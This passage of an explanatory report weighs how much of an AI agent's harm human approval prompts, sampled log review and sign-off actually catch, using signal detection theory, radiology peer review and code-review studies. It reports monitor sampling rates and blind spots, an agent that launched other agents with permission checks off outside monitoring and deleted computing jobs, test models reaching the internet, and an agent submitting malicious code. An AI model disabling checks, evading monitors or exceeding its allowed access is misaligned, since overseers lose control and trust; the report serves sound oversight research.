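An average rate of harm can also hide much rarer dangers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to see. In the company's case, 1% of actions are harmful, but an attempt to delete a live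 database once a year would be only one action in 52,000.

### Why a careful reviewer approves more when harm is rare

Some of this behaviour is a sensible response to the odds that an action is harmful. Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no judgements, has separate measures for how well a person can tell harmful actions from harmless ones and how suspicious an action must look before she refuses it.

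Suppose the engineer gives every action a suspicion score. Some harmless actions look odd, so their scores vary, following a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of harmful actions follow a curve of the same shape with an average of 2. The distance between the averages in standard deviations, called *d′* ("d-prime"), measures how well she can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. Here it is 2. The curves overlap, so some harmful actions look less suspicious than some harmless ones. She chooses a cut-off and refuses every action that scores above it.

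If half of all actions are harmful, a score of 1 is equally likely to come from a harmful or a harmless action, because it lies halfway between the two averages. An action with a higher score is probably harmful, so she makes the fewest errors by refusing every action that scores above 1. This cut-off is one standard deviation below the harmful actions' average, and 84% of a bell curve lies above that point, so she catches 84% of the harmful actions. She also refuses the 16% of harmless actions that score above 1.

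When only 1% of actions are harmful, harmless actions outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. An action with a score of 1 is now 99 times as likely to be harmless as harmful, so refusing it would usually be a mistake. To make the fewest errors, the engineer should refuse an action only if its score is at least 99 times as typical of harmful actions as of harmless ones. For these two curves, that ratio at a score of *x* is e^(2*x* − 2), which reaches 99 when *x* is about 3.3. This cut-off is 1.3 standard deviations above the average score of harmful actions. Only about 10% of harmful actions score that high, so she now catches one of the week's ten, even though she is as perceptive as before.

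She makes about 9.5 errors a week with this cut-off, nearly all of them misses. She would make ten if she approved everything without reading. Someone who only wants to be right as often as possible therefore has little reason to read the requests.

Minimising errors makes sense only if all errors are equally bad, and losing a database is much worse than delaying a restart. The best cut-off takes account of this:

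cut-off = *d′*/2 + (1/*d′*) × ln[((1 − *b*)/*b*) × (cost of a needless refusal / cost of a miss)]

Here *b* is the base rate, and ln is the natural logarithm. If a miss counts 99 times as much as a needless refusal, the ratio of 1/99 cancels the 99-to-1 odds. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the cut-off returns to 1 and the catch rate to 84%. But she also refuses 16% of the 990 harmless actions, about 157 a week.

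| How much a miss counts, compared with a needless refusal | Cut-off | Harmful actions caught, of 10 | Harmless actions refused, of 990 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 99.9% |
| 10 times as much | 2.1 | 4.4 | 16 | 98% |
| 99 times as much | 1.0 | 8.4 | 157 | 83% |

A manager who wants a high catch rate from this engineer has to accept that about 19 of every 20 refusals will be needless. If he complains about them, she will probably raise her cut-off for refusing an action and catch fewer harmful ones. Telling her how much is at stake may not be enough to prevent this. In the search experiments in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found more rare targets when the rewards were unequal, but rarity influenced them more than reward did.

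The pooled results of Caruso and colleagues support the model. When targets were rare, people raised their cut-offs substantially, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not detectably change. The size of the shift is less certain because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which may mean that researchers left weaker results unpublished. The shift was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. An engineer seldom learns that, so rarity may affect her less than it affected many participants.

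The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study fit the model less well. A change in cut-off alone would have lowered their false alarm rate from 27% in the laboratory to about 10% in the clinic, but it fell only to 20%. There were only 50 healthy cases, so chance may explain part of the discrepancy. The radiologists may also have been less perceptive during a normal working day.

The model can also help explain the approval experiments, because the shares of harmful and harmless requests that people refused give an estimate of *d′*. This estimate is about 1.8 for Yan's participants who judged every action and 1.3 for the people who saw Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt. A *d′* of 2 is therefore a slightly generous assumption for plainly worded requests.

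Anthropic's testers did much worse than rarity alone would predict. Claude Code's users refuse 3% of prompts in general. A reviewer with a *d′* of 2 who refused harmless commands at that rate would catch about 55% of dangerous ones, but the testers caught only 13.6%. If they too refused about 3% of ordinary commands, their *d′* was only about 0.8, even though the commands were clearly dangerous. Many of them were probably not reading the commands, which would also fit the fall in refusals as prompts accumulated. Persuading such people to be stricter would mostly produce more needless refusals, because they can't tell which commands are dangerous without reading them.

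### People who reject sound advice

People also ignore machines that are right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who could use a language model scored 76%, and those who had only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians may have gained so little from the model because some rejected its answers, while others asked it poor questions or didn't use it much.

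Goddard notes that healthcare researchers had paid far more attention to clinicians who ignore decision support than to those who rely on it too much. The doctors who dismissed relevant drug alerts belong to the first group. Not every trial finds that clinicians copy what a machine writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors didn't simply adopt the chatbot's text in ordinary work, but it doesn't show whether they would have noticed a serious error in it.

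Rejecting a sound proposal from an agent loses the company some useful work, but rejecting a sound warning from a checker lets a harmful action go ahead. An engineer may well trust the agent, which helps her finish her work, and distrust the checker, which interrupts it. Both attitudes would lead her to approve deleting the live database.

People's preferences also affect which advice they take. A 2025 study of about 1,400 professionals who oversaw AI recommendations, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that their own preferences and those of their organisations influenced their decisions. An engineer told to cut the storage bill may therefore be too ready to believe that a database is unused.

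### Choosing approvers

The person who asked for the work often approves the agent's actions, and is badly placed to do so. A needless refusal delays her own task, while a harmful action mostly hurts the company and its customers, so she is likely to approve actions that they would consider too risky. A better approver for dangerous actions is someone who would suffer from the damage, such as the person responsible for the database, and whose manager won't blame them for a delay.

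That person also has to feel responsible. In Skitka's experiment, students who thought the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, but they were asked about this after the flights, so they may have been explaining their own behaviour. Goddard's review includes three studies that tried to make people more accountable. Automation bias fell in two of them. It did not fall in the third, but participants who already felt accountable made fewer errors. Adding someone's name to an approval form may therefore achieve little if they assume the agent has done the checking.

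Experience in the subject helps, since the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions. It is less likely to help people notice harmful actions that are rare, because professionals and novices behaved similarly in Caruso and colleagues' analysis. Skills may also fade in people who only supervise. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents can wear down the skills needed to oversee them. Both arguments rest on research into other kinds of automation and AI use, and neither source measures how quickly people who approve agents' actions lose their skill. Still, an engineer who has not restored a database herself for two years is probably a poor judge of whether a deletion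 is recoverable.

Job titles and years of service may also matter less than differences between individuals. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that some people are predictably better than others at finding rare targets. If the same is true of reviewing permission prompts, a company could gain a lot by testing candidates on requests it already knows to be harmful or harmless. Most of the requests in the test should be harmless, because someone who does well when half the requests are harmful may still approve nearly all of the harmful ones when they make up 1%.

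## What does reviewing a sample catch?

An engineer who can't carefully read 1,000 requests a week may be able to read 50. At five minutes each, 50 take about four hours, while all 1,000 would take 83. But she then sees only 5% of the agent's actions, usually after they have happened. In the company's example, a random sample of that size would stop at most about 1.5% of harmful actions. Sampling is much better for estimating how often the agent does harm, although the estimate depends on how many harmful actions the reviewer notices and reports.

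### The chance of finding a harmful action

Let *f* now stand for the fraction of actions that the engineer samples, and *d* for the share of harmful actions she recognises when she reads them. She finds a particular harmful action only if it lands in her sample and she recognises it, so:

chance of finding one harmful action = *f* × *d*

Her chance of missing that action is 1 − *fd*. If there are *k* harmful actions and she samples each one independently, she misses them all with probability (1 − *fd*)^*k*. Therefore:

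chance of finding at least one of *k* = 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*k*

Suppose she recognises half of the harmful actions she reads, which is close to what people managed in the two small approval experiments. With ten harmful actions a week, the formulas give these results:

| Share of actions sampled | Chance of finding a particular harmful action | Chance of finding at least one in a week | Chance of finding at least one in four weeks |
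|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 5% | 18% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 22% | 64% |
| 20% | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 100% | 50% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |

With a 5% sample, she will probably find something within a month, but she finds only one harmful action in 40. Her catch rate is even lower, at most 1.5% (0.05 × 0.5 × 0.6), because only six of the ten are reversible and some of those will have done their damage before she reads about them.

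Finding one harmful action can prevent others if the agent keeps making the same mistake. But on average, the agent will have made that mistake about 40 times before the reviewer notices it, which takes four weeks at ten mistakes a week.

The second formula also assumes that harmful actions are spread out. An agent that misunderstands a task may take all ten harmful actions in one session. If the engineer reads 5% of sessions from start to finish, she has only a 5% chance of opening that one. If she does open it, she will see all ten actions together and might understand them better than if she saw one alone.

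Anthropic's search for four incidents illustrates how hard it is to find a rare harm. In each incident, a model taking a cybersecurity test reached the open internet because someone had misconfigured the test. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, one incident happened in January 2026 but nobody discovered it until August. An earlier search of 141,006 runs had left out some transcripts, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan picked out. If each incident filled one transcript, a person who read a million of the 481 million at random would have had less than a 1% chance of opening any of the four.

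### Estimating how often harm occurs

The fraction of actions sampled matters for catching harm, but the accuracy of an estimate of how common harm is depends mostly on the number sampled. A random sample of 300 actions gives about as accurate an estimate whether the agent took 6,000 actions or six million.

Suppose the engineer reads 300 actions over six weeks and finds nothing harmful. If a share *p* of all actions is harmful and she recognises every harmful action she reads, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. That chance is about 5% when *p* is 1% and smaller when *p* is higher, so she can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%.

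The general version is called the rule of three:

upper limit on the rate of harm = 3/*n*

*n* is the number of actions reviewed without finding harm. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described the rule in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

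If the reviewer notices only a fraction *d* of the harm, the limit becomes 3/(*nd*). An engineer who notices half of it can say only that the rate is below about 2%. If she notices 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the limit rises to about 7%. She can't work out *d* from the sample, so the company has to measure it separately, for example with seeded tests, which slip harmless items that look harmful into her reviews.

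In the company's example, the true rate of harmful actions is 1%, so the agent takes about 60 of them in those six weeks. An engineer who notices half of the harmful actions she reads still has a 22% chance of finding none in her 300 actions, so finding none would not show that the agent is safe.

Now suppose she finds two harmful actions. Since she notices only half, the best estimate is four in 300, or 1.3%. Allowing only for chance, the 95% interval is about 0.2% to 4.8%. The company has learned that the rate of harm is probably nearer one action in 100 than one in ten, but the sample is too small to tell whether a new safeguard had halved it.

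The engineer can learn little from even a large sample about a very rare disaster, such as the once-a-year attempt to delete a live database. To show that the rate is no higher than one in 52,000 actions, the engineer would need to review 156,000 actions, everything the agent does in three years, without finding such an attempt.

A larger sample also doesn't correct a reviewer's mistakes. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible came from 998,481 random calls, so the sampling error is only about 0.02 percentage points. But according to jc-aiwiki, Claude classified the calls, and nobody inspected them by hand, for privacy reasons. If Claude wrongly labelled even one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, more than half of the calls counted in the 0.8% would actually be reversible.

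### Choosing the risky actions

The engineer can catch more by mostly reviewing actions that are more likely to be harmful. Suppose 100 of the week's 1,000 actions are deletions, changes of access and emails to customers, and these include eight of the ten harmful actions. She still reads 50 actions, but takes 40 from this riskier group and ten from the other 900.

| | Random sample | Weighted sample |
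|---|---|---|
| Risky actions read, of 100 | About 5 | 40 |
| Routine actions read, of 900 | About 45 | 10 |
| Harmful actions noticed in an average week | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| Chance of noticing at least one in a week | 22% | 83% |
| Share of the sample that is harmful | 1% | 6.4% |

She finds more than six times as much harm for the same work. If all four irreversible actions are in the risky group, her catch rate rises from 1.5% to about 8%. The rate is still low because she skips 60 of the risky actions and reads the others too late to prevent irreversible damage.

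The last row shows why she can't use the weighted sample directly as an estimate. A manager who saw that 6.4% of the reviewed actions were harmful might think the agent was six times as dangerous as it is. To correct this, she has to count each action in proportion to how many it represents:

estimated harmful actions = (1/*d*) × sum over groups of (harmful actions found × group size / actions reviewed)

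Each risky action she reads represents 2.5 actions, and each routine one represents 90. If she finds two harmful actions in the risky group and none in the routine group, she estimates 2 × 2.5 / 0.5, or ten harmful actions for the week. If she also finds one in the routine group, the estimate rises by 180.

Weighting the sample away from routine actions makes the estimate for them less reliable. After six weeks, the reviewer has read only 60 of them. If all 60 looked harmless, up to 10% of routine actions could still be harmful, because she notices only half of harmful actions. A random sample would have included about 270 routine actions, and if those all looked harmless too, the limit would be about 2%.

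The gain also depends on correctly identifying which actions are risky. If only one of the ten harmful actions were in the risky group, the weighted sample would find no more of them than the random one, and if none were, it would find less than a quarter as many. This is a danger with agents because harmful commands can look routine. Some random sampling of apparently routine actions is therefore worth keeping, even though it seldom finds anything.

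*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends reading more logs from any category that is rare but important. For agents, it also suggests picking runs that hit errors and runs that finished in suspiciously few steps, where the model may have found an unintended shortcut.

In a similar practice, radiologists in a Norwegian study chose which abdominal CT scans a colleague should also read. The second readings led to clinically important changes in 14% of 1,071 reports (reviewed in Geijer and Geijer, 2018, *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review*). The radiologists probably chose difficult scans, so this doesn't mean that 14% of all abdominal CT reports needed changing. Geijer and Geijer suggest reserving systematic second readings for high-risk types of examination.

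Software can also select the cases to review. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, an AI system listed cases where its findings differed from the radiologist's report, and other radiologists then checked whether the differences mattered. This method can catch only errors that the AI system detects.

### What radiologists report about each other's work

Radiology offers unusually good evidence on sampled review because the images can be read again later. In the American College of Radiology's RADPEER programme, a radiologist looks at a colleague's earlier scan and report and gives a score from 1 (agreement) to 4 (strong disagreement). *Performance results for a workstation-integrated radiology peer review quality assurance program* describes how 66 radiologists in a private practice used this scale to review 29,044 randomly chosen cases. They reported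 a disagreement in 0.69% of cases and a clinically significant one in 0.42%.

These figures look too low. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites an everyday error rate of 3% to 5%. If the practice's true rate was 4%, its reviewers reported only about a sixth of the errors. They had an advantage over the original radiologist, because they reviewed the earlier scan while reading a newer one of the same patient.

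Radiologists disagree far more often when they can't see the first report. Brady describes a 2010 study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which three experienced radiologists reread 60 CT scans this way. They had major disagreements with colleagues' reports in 26% of cases, and with their own earlier reports in 32%.

Comparing 26% with 0.42% would exaggerate the under-reporting. Abdominal CT scans are harder to read than many of the images in an outpatient practice. And if radiologists disagree with themselves in a third of cases, many disagreements must come from mistakes in the second reading or from real ambiguity. The gap is smaller among CT scans alone. The average rate of major disagreement was 2.0% across 43 studies where the second radiologist could see the first report, and 12.1% across five studies where the second radiologist could not, though the 95% interval for that figure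 is wide (4% to 29%).

Reviewers notice more warning signs when they know the outcome. In another study that Brady cites, radiologists reviewed earlier mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with breast cancer. They saw signs of cancer in 41% of the mammograms when they didn't know about the diagnosis and in 75% when they did. An engineer who reviews an agent's log after an outage will similarly see warning signs that she might have missed in an ordinary sample.

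The design of the review also changes what people report. *Integration of Peer Review in PACS Results in a Marked Increase* (Yacoub, Obara and Bova, 2019) studied 24 radiologists who began using a new review tool built into their image-viewing software. The tool selected cases at random and hid the original radiologist's name. The average rate of significant disagreements rose from 0.19% to 0.93%. Fourteen colleagues in other specialties who kept the old system reported none before or after the change.

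The original reports probably didn't become five times worse in a few months, so the old system must have missed most of what the new one found. Radiology Business' *Integrating peer review into PACS helps boost radiologists’ ability to find discrepancies* gives three possible reasons. The new tool needed fewer clicks, radiologists could no longer choose easy cases, and they didn't know whose work they were judging. All three changed at once, so the study doesn't show how much each one contributed.

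Even a randomly selected sample can become biased if reviewers skip cases. In *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, radiologists left 24% of their assigned reviews undone, and one radiologist left 74% undone. If they skipped the hard cases, the cases they did review were no longer a random sample and probably contained fewer errors.

Fear of harming a colleague's record may also keep people from reporting errors. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* reports that scoring radiologists' errors leads to under-reporting, and that reports increased when hospitals used the cases for learning instead. Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* describes one department that tried both. Nearly 1,700 random reviews found 44 minor errors and no serious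 ones, while radiologists submitted 190 cases for discussion at a learning conference, including 94 significant errors and 36 major ones. Radiologists submitted those cases because they already suspected an error, so the submissions show how many errors the random reviews did not find, but not how common errors are.

According to *Redefining the Practice of Peer Review Through Intelligent Automation Part 2* (2017), the usual 5% random sample may seriously underestimate the error rate. An estimate from a small random sample can easily be wrong by chance, but it isn't consistently too low, because a case with an error is as likely to be picked as any other. Consistent underestimates come from errors that reviewers miss or don't report.

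An engineer has less reason to protect an agent than to protect a colleague. But if she or a colleague approved the agent's action, reporting a problem with it also exposes the approver's mistake. Someone outside the team could review the action without seeing who approved it or how the agent justified it.

### How AI companies sample their agents' logs

AI companies have begun to describe how they review their own agents, and they usually have a model read far more than people do. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) gives the sampling rates for a monitor that reads both the prompts sent to the company's models and their responses. It covers 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. A second stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 records of agent runs a week to researchers.

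This risk-weighted sampling failed where the weighting was wrong. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in traffic where the monitor sampled only 0.2% of records. Even if the monitor recognised every harmful record it read, it would have had only about a 2% chance of finding at least one of ten harmful records.

Reviewing a sample can't catch problems in activity that a company doesn't log. ai.rud.is also describes an Anthropic employee's agent that started other agents with permission checks turned off, outside the automated monitoring. One of these agents deleted a large number of computing jobs, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

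*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses alerts to select which logs to review. When security software reports unusual behaviour by OpenAI's coding agent, a second AI agent reads the logs, including the user's request and any approvals, and passes its analysis to the security team. This can direct people quickly to a suspicious action, but OpenAI doesn't say how many harmful actions raise no alert.

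To find out what its software missed, a company has to read a random sample of what the software passed as harmless. Anthropic did a related review after discovering that contractors had held 133 million exchanges with its models while filters for dangerous biology were off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reading flagged transcripts shows whether the flags were right, but not what the model missed. If staff also read 300 random unflagged exchanges and found nothing harmful, the rate of harmful exchanges could still be as high as about 1% by the rule of three, which would be more than a million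 exchanges.

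## What does signing off finished work catch?

A person who signs off an agent's work sees the result and perhaps a log of how the agent got there. She can miss harm that the result doesn't show, and she can't reverse permanent harm. People also miss errors in the result itself. In a small experiment where the participants' only job was to check an agent's answers, they caught just over half of the wrong ones. Sign-off probably catches between 5% and 20% of harmful actions.

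### What the finished work shows

The engineer can look at the company's storage bill and confirm in a minute that the agent's sixty deletions cut it by a fifth, but the bill doesn't show which files are gone. If the agent deleted last year's tax records, the loss may go unnoticed until an accountant needs them.

Some harmful actions leave no trace in the finished work. An agent writing a report might read a colleague's private messages, send a customer's details to an outside service, or give itself wider access than it needs, and still produce an excellent report. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners understand their agents mainly through what they can review, such as outputs, changes and logs, and are less sure what happens out of view. This may be one reason many developers who review code carefully still approve actions without reading them.

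Reading a log helps only if the log is complete and accurate. The company can record every deletion in its storage system independently of the agent's account. The agent's own summary is weaker evidence because it may repeat the agent's misunderstandings.

Like any approval after the event, sign-off can catch at most six of the company's ten harmful actions, and fewer if the work takes a long time. If the storage system keeps deleted files for seven days and the engineer signs off on the tenth day, she can no longer restore a file deleted at the start.

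### Checking an agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, the research prototype that asks its user before irreversible actions. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. These are the results for attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems:

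| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online order | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These figures measure how often the person and the agent together failed, not how often the person missed an error. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

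The failed pizza order shows the danger of relying on the agent's own log. The participant had added two side dishes, and the log recorded three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two items. An engineer who reads "backup completed" in an agent's log can make the same mistake unless they check the backup itself.

The second study tested three ways of summarizing finished work. Participants recognized 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 of 23 with a short text linked to evidence, and 15 of 23 with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was tested on different tasks, so the flowchart may have had harder ones. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart could encourage this mistake, because it shows a sensible plan without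 showing whether the agent carried out each step properly.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant part of the log. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
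| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the percentages and average scores that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but only because participants rejected two fewer right answers. They caught no more errors than before, and they felt surer of their judgments when they missed one. The checklist may have contributed to this false confidence because it put a green tick beside any requirement that the agent's log recorded as complete, even if the log was wrong.

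Twelve participants are too few to settle much. They caught 13 of 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 72%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because each participant contributed two of the 24 answers. The 41 seconds saved could also be due to chance, and the study could easily have missed a moderate rise or fall in accuracy. The evidence for higher confidence in missed errors is a little stronger, though its interval only just excludes no difference.

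The 54% is probably too high for ordinary sign-off because of the study's conditions. Participants knew that their job was to find errors, had about five minutes for each task, and could use a browser. Many therefore redid the task themselves, and several said they wouldn't take that much trouble in everyday life. On the other hand, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues preferred tasks that nobody could check from a single screenshot, and an engineer might do better with results from systems she knows well.

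### Reviewing code that agents write

Sign-off is routine in software development. When a developer proposes a change (a pull request) to shared code, a colleague usually reviews it before it is merged. Experiments suggest that reviewers miss serious faults they are capable of recognizing.

*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) tested this in an experiment with a common weakness, in which a program fails to check what users type into it. An attacker can exploit it by typing commands where the program expects, say, a name. Developers first reviewed the code as usual. The researchers then told those who had missed the weakness that the code contained one, and asked them to look again. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) reports that developers often missed the weakness in the first review, although it is well known and easy to detect, but that a significant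 share of them found it after the warning.

Those developers evidently had the knowledge but weren't looking for the problem. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. A security checklist produced no significant further improvement, even when tailored to the vulnerabilities in the code. If a company asks a reviewer only whether an agent's work is good enough, she is therefore likely to miss harm that she would have found if asked about it.

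Reviewers can also get help from AI. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers did 72 reviews of code with planted problems. Starting from a review written by ChatGPT significantly increased only the number of minor problems they found. Newer models do better, and *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that the best AI reviewer found 71.9% of the bugs in a benchmark built from real code changes.

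The researchers chose the benchmark's bugs so that human reviewers had caught half of them before merging and missed the other half, so the 50% human catch rate doesn't measure how well people review. The AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together they would have caught 82.1% of the bugs. An AI reviewer can add a lot to a human one, although it is more likely to miss the bugs that people miss.

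These results show how well people review changes when they do review them. In practice, many changes written with AI get little visible review. *On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared changes to the same open-source projects over the same period. No other person commented on or reviewed 79.0% of the merged changes that people wrote with an agent's help, compared with 19.8% of those submitted without an agent. Changes from contributors with no earlier code in the project took an average of about four hours to merge when made with an agent, and 3.7 days when made without one.

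Carelessness may explain less of the difference than it seems to. Gao and colleagues suspect that people used agents for easier tasks, and a project's maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment. Reviewers also paid attention to changes submitted from the agents' own accounts. Fewer than 2% of the merged ones had no human comment or review. Perhaps when a change had a person's name on it, reviewers assumed that person had already checked it.

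Another comparison within the same projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), found a much smaller gap. Agent-written changes received a review 71% of the time, slightly more often than human-written ones. But AI did all the reviewing for 58% of the reviewed agent-written changes, so people visibly reviewed only about 30% of all agent-written changes. When people do take part, they may be no less thorough with AI-generated code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on it than on human-written code.

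Reviewers can spend more time on code without examining it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files. Some passages were labelled as written by a language model, although people had written all of the code. Participants looked longer at the labelled passages, up to 60% longer when the code was complex. But their eyes moved in jumps of about the same length, which suggests that they read no more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many of them participants found, so the study can't show whether the extra time helped.

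Companies can also produce more code than their staff can review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, their output had nearly doubled. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comments.

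The share of changes that developers later reversed or had to fix nevertheless stayed flat. A separate study, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), found that agent-written changes were less likely to introduce bugs than human-written ones. These results are good evidence that lighter review hasn't caused a large increase in obvious faults. The agents may write sound code, or automated reviewers may catch most of the mistakes. But both studies can count only problems that somebody later noticed, and neither covers what the agents did on the developers' computers while writing the code.

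### Signatures on court filings

Sign-off can become a formality, as when lawyers sign court filings that cite invented cases. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a 2023 case in which a New York judge penalized two lawyers for filing a brief full of court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

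An invented citation should be easy for the signer to catch and remove before filing. It is visible in the finished document, and a free online tool can show whether the cited case exists, but most of these signers probably never checked.

The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth-quarter count was 117 in late November. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools, so the fall is not evidence that people have started checking. A lawyer who signs everything unread will file fewer invented citations as the software improves, even though she still catches none of them.

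Nobody can calculate a catch rate from the database, because it leaves out every invented citation that a lawyer removed before signing. It covers only invented material that led to a court decision, so the total number of fake citations must be larger, according to its description as quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

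Other errors take more work to find. Hicks points out that an AI system may cite a real case that doesn't support the argument, which can be discovered only by reading the case. It may also drop a strong argument, and only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute is likely to notice. Some courts have responded by asking for more explicit assurances. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new court rule that requires filings to include a statement verifying that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. This makes it clearer whom to blame, but people can still sign the statement without checking the citations.

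Sign-off can also stop harmful work. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in its *Incident Report* that a human reviewer had refused malicious code that an AI agent submitted to a public software project.

### How many harmful actions sign-off catches

No study has measured the catch rate of sign-off directly, but the available figures allow a rough estimate for coding agents. In Zhong and colleagues' reports of damaged files, 42% of cases involved harm outside the project folder, so someone who reviews only the finished project could have seen the harm in at most 58%. Some loss was permanent in 40% of the cases with a known outcome, which leaves 60% that a reviewer might have reversed. If she notices 54% of what she can see, as participants did in the third Magentic-UI study, then:

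catch rate = 0.58 × 0.54 × 0.60 = 19%

A reviewer as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, who noticed only 13.6%, would catch about 5%. That is usually none or one of the company's ten harmful actions a week, and two at best.

The three shares come from different settings, so the result could be quite inaccurate. The 58% is probably too high, because a change can damage files that don't appear in the comparison a reviewer sees. The 60% may be too low for harm inside a project, where developers usually keep earlier versions of their files. The 54% comes from checking answers to questions, which is a different task from noticing a harmful deletion among hundreds of changes.

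A complete log would let the engineer review every action the agent took. If she still noticed 54% of the harmful ones, her catch rate would rise to about 32%. But she would probably notice a smaller share, because she would have to read all sixty deletions behind the storage bill along with everything else the agent did.

### Checking before the end

A reviewer who checks the work partway through can stop an error before the agent builds on it. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 48 people monitored agents and repaired their mistakes, both with checks at intermediate steps and with a single check at the end. Thirty-nine (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, which also reduced average task completion time by 13.5%.

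Zhou and colleagues scheduled the checks using a model based on an earlier study of eight people. When those people saw that a result was wrong, they usually went through the agent's history from the beginning to find the error. After they corrected it, the agent had to redo the work that followed. The model chooses when to check so as to minimize the expected total time, on the condition that the agent eventually completes the task correctly. More frequent checks take more of the person's time but leave less work to redo after an error.

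A simplified calculation shows the trade-off. An extra check saves time if:

*q* × *d* × *s* > *c*

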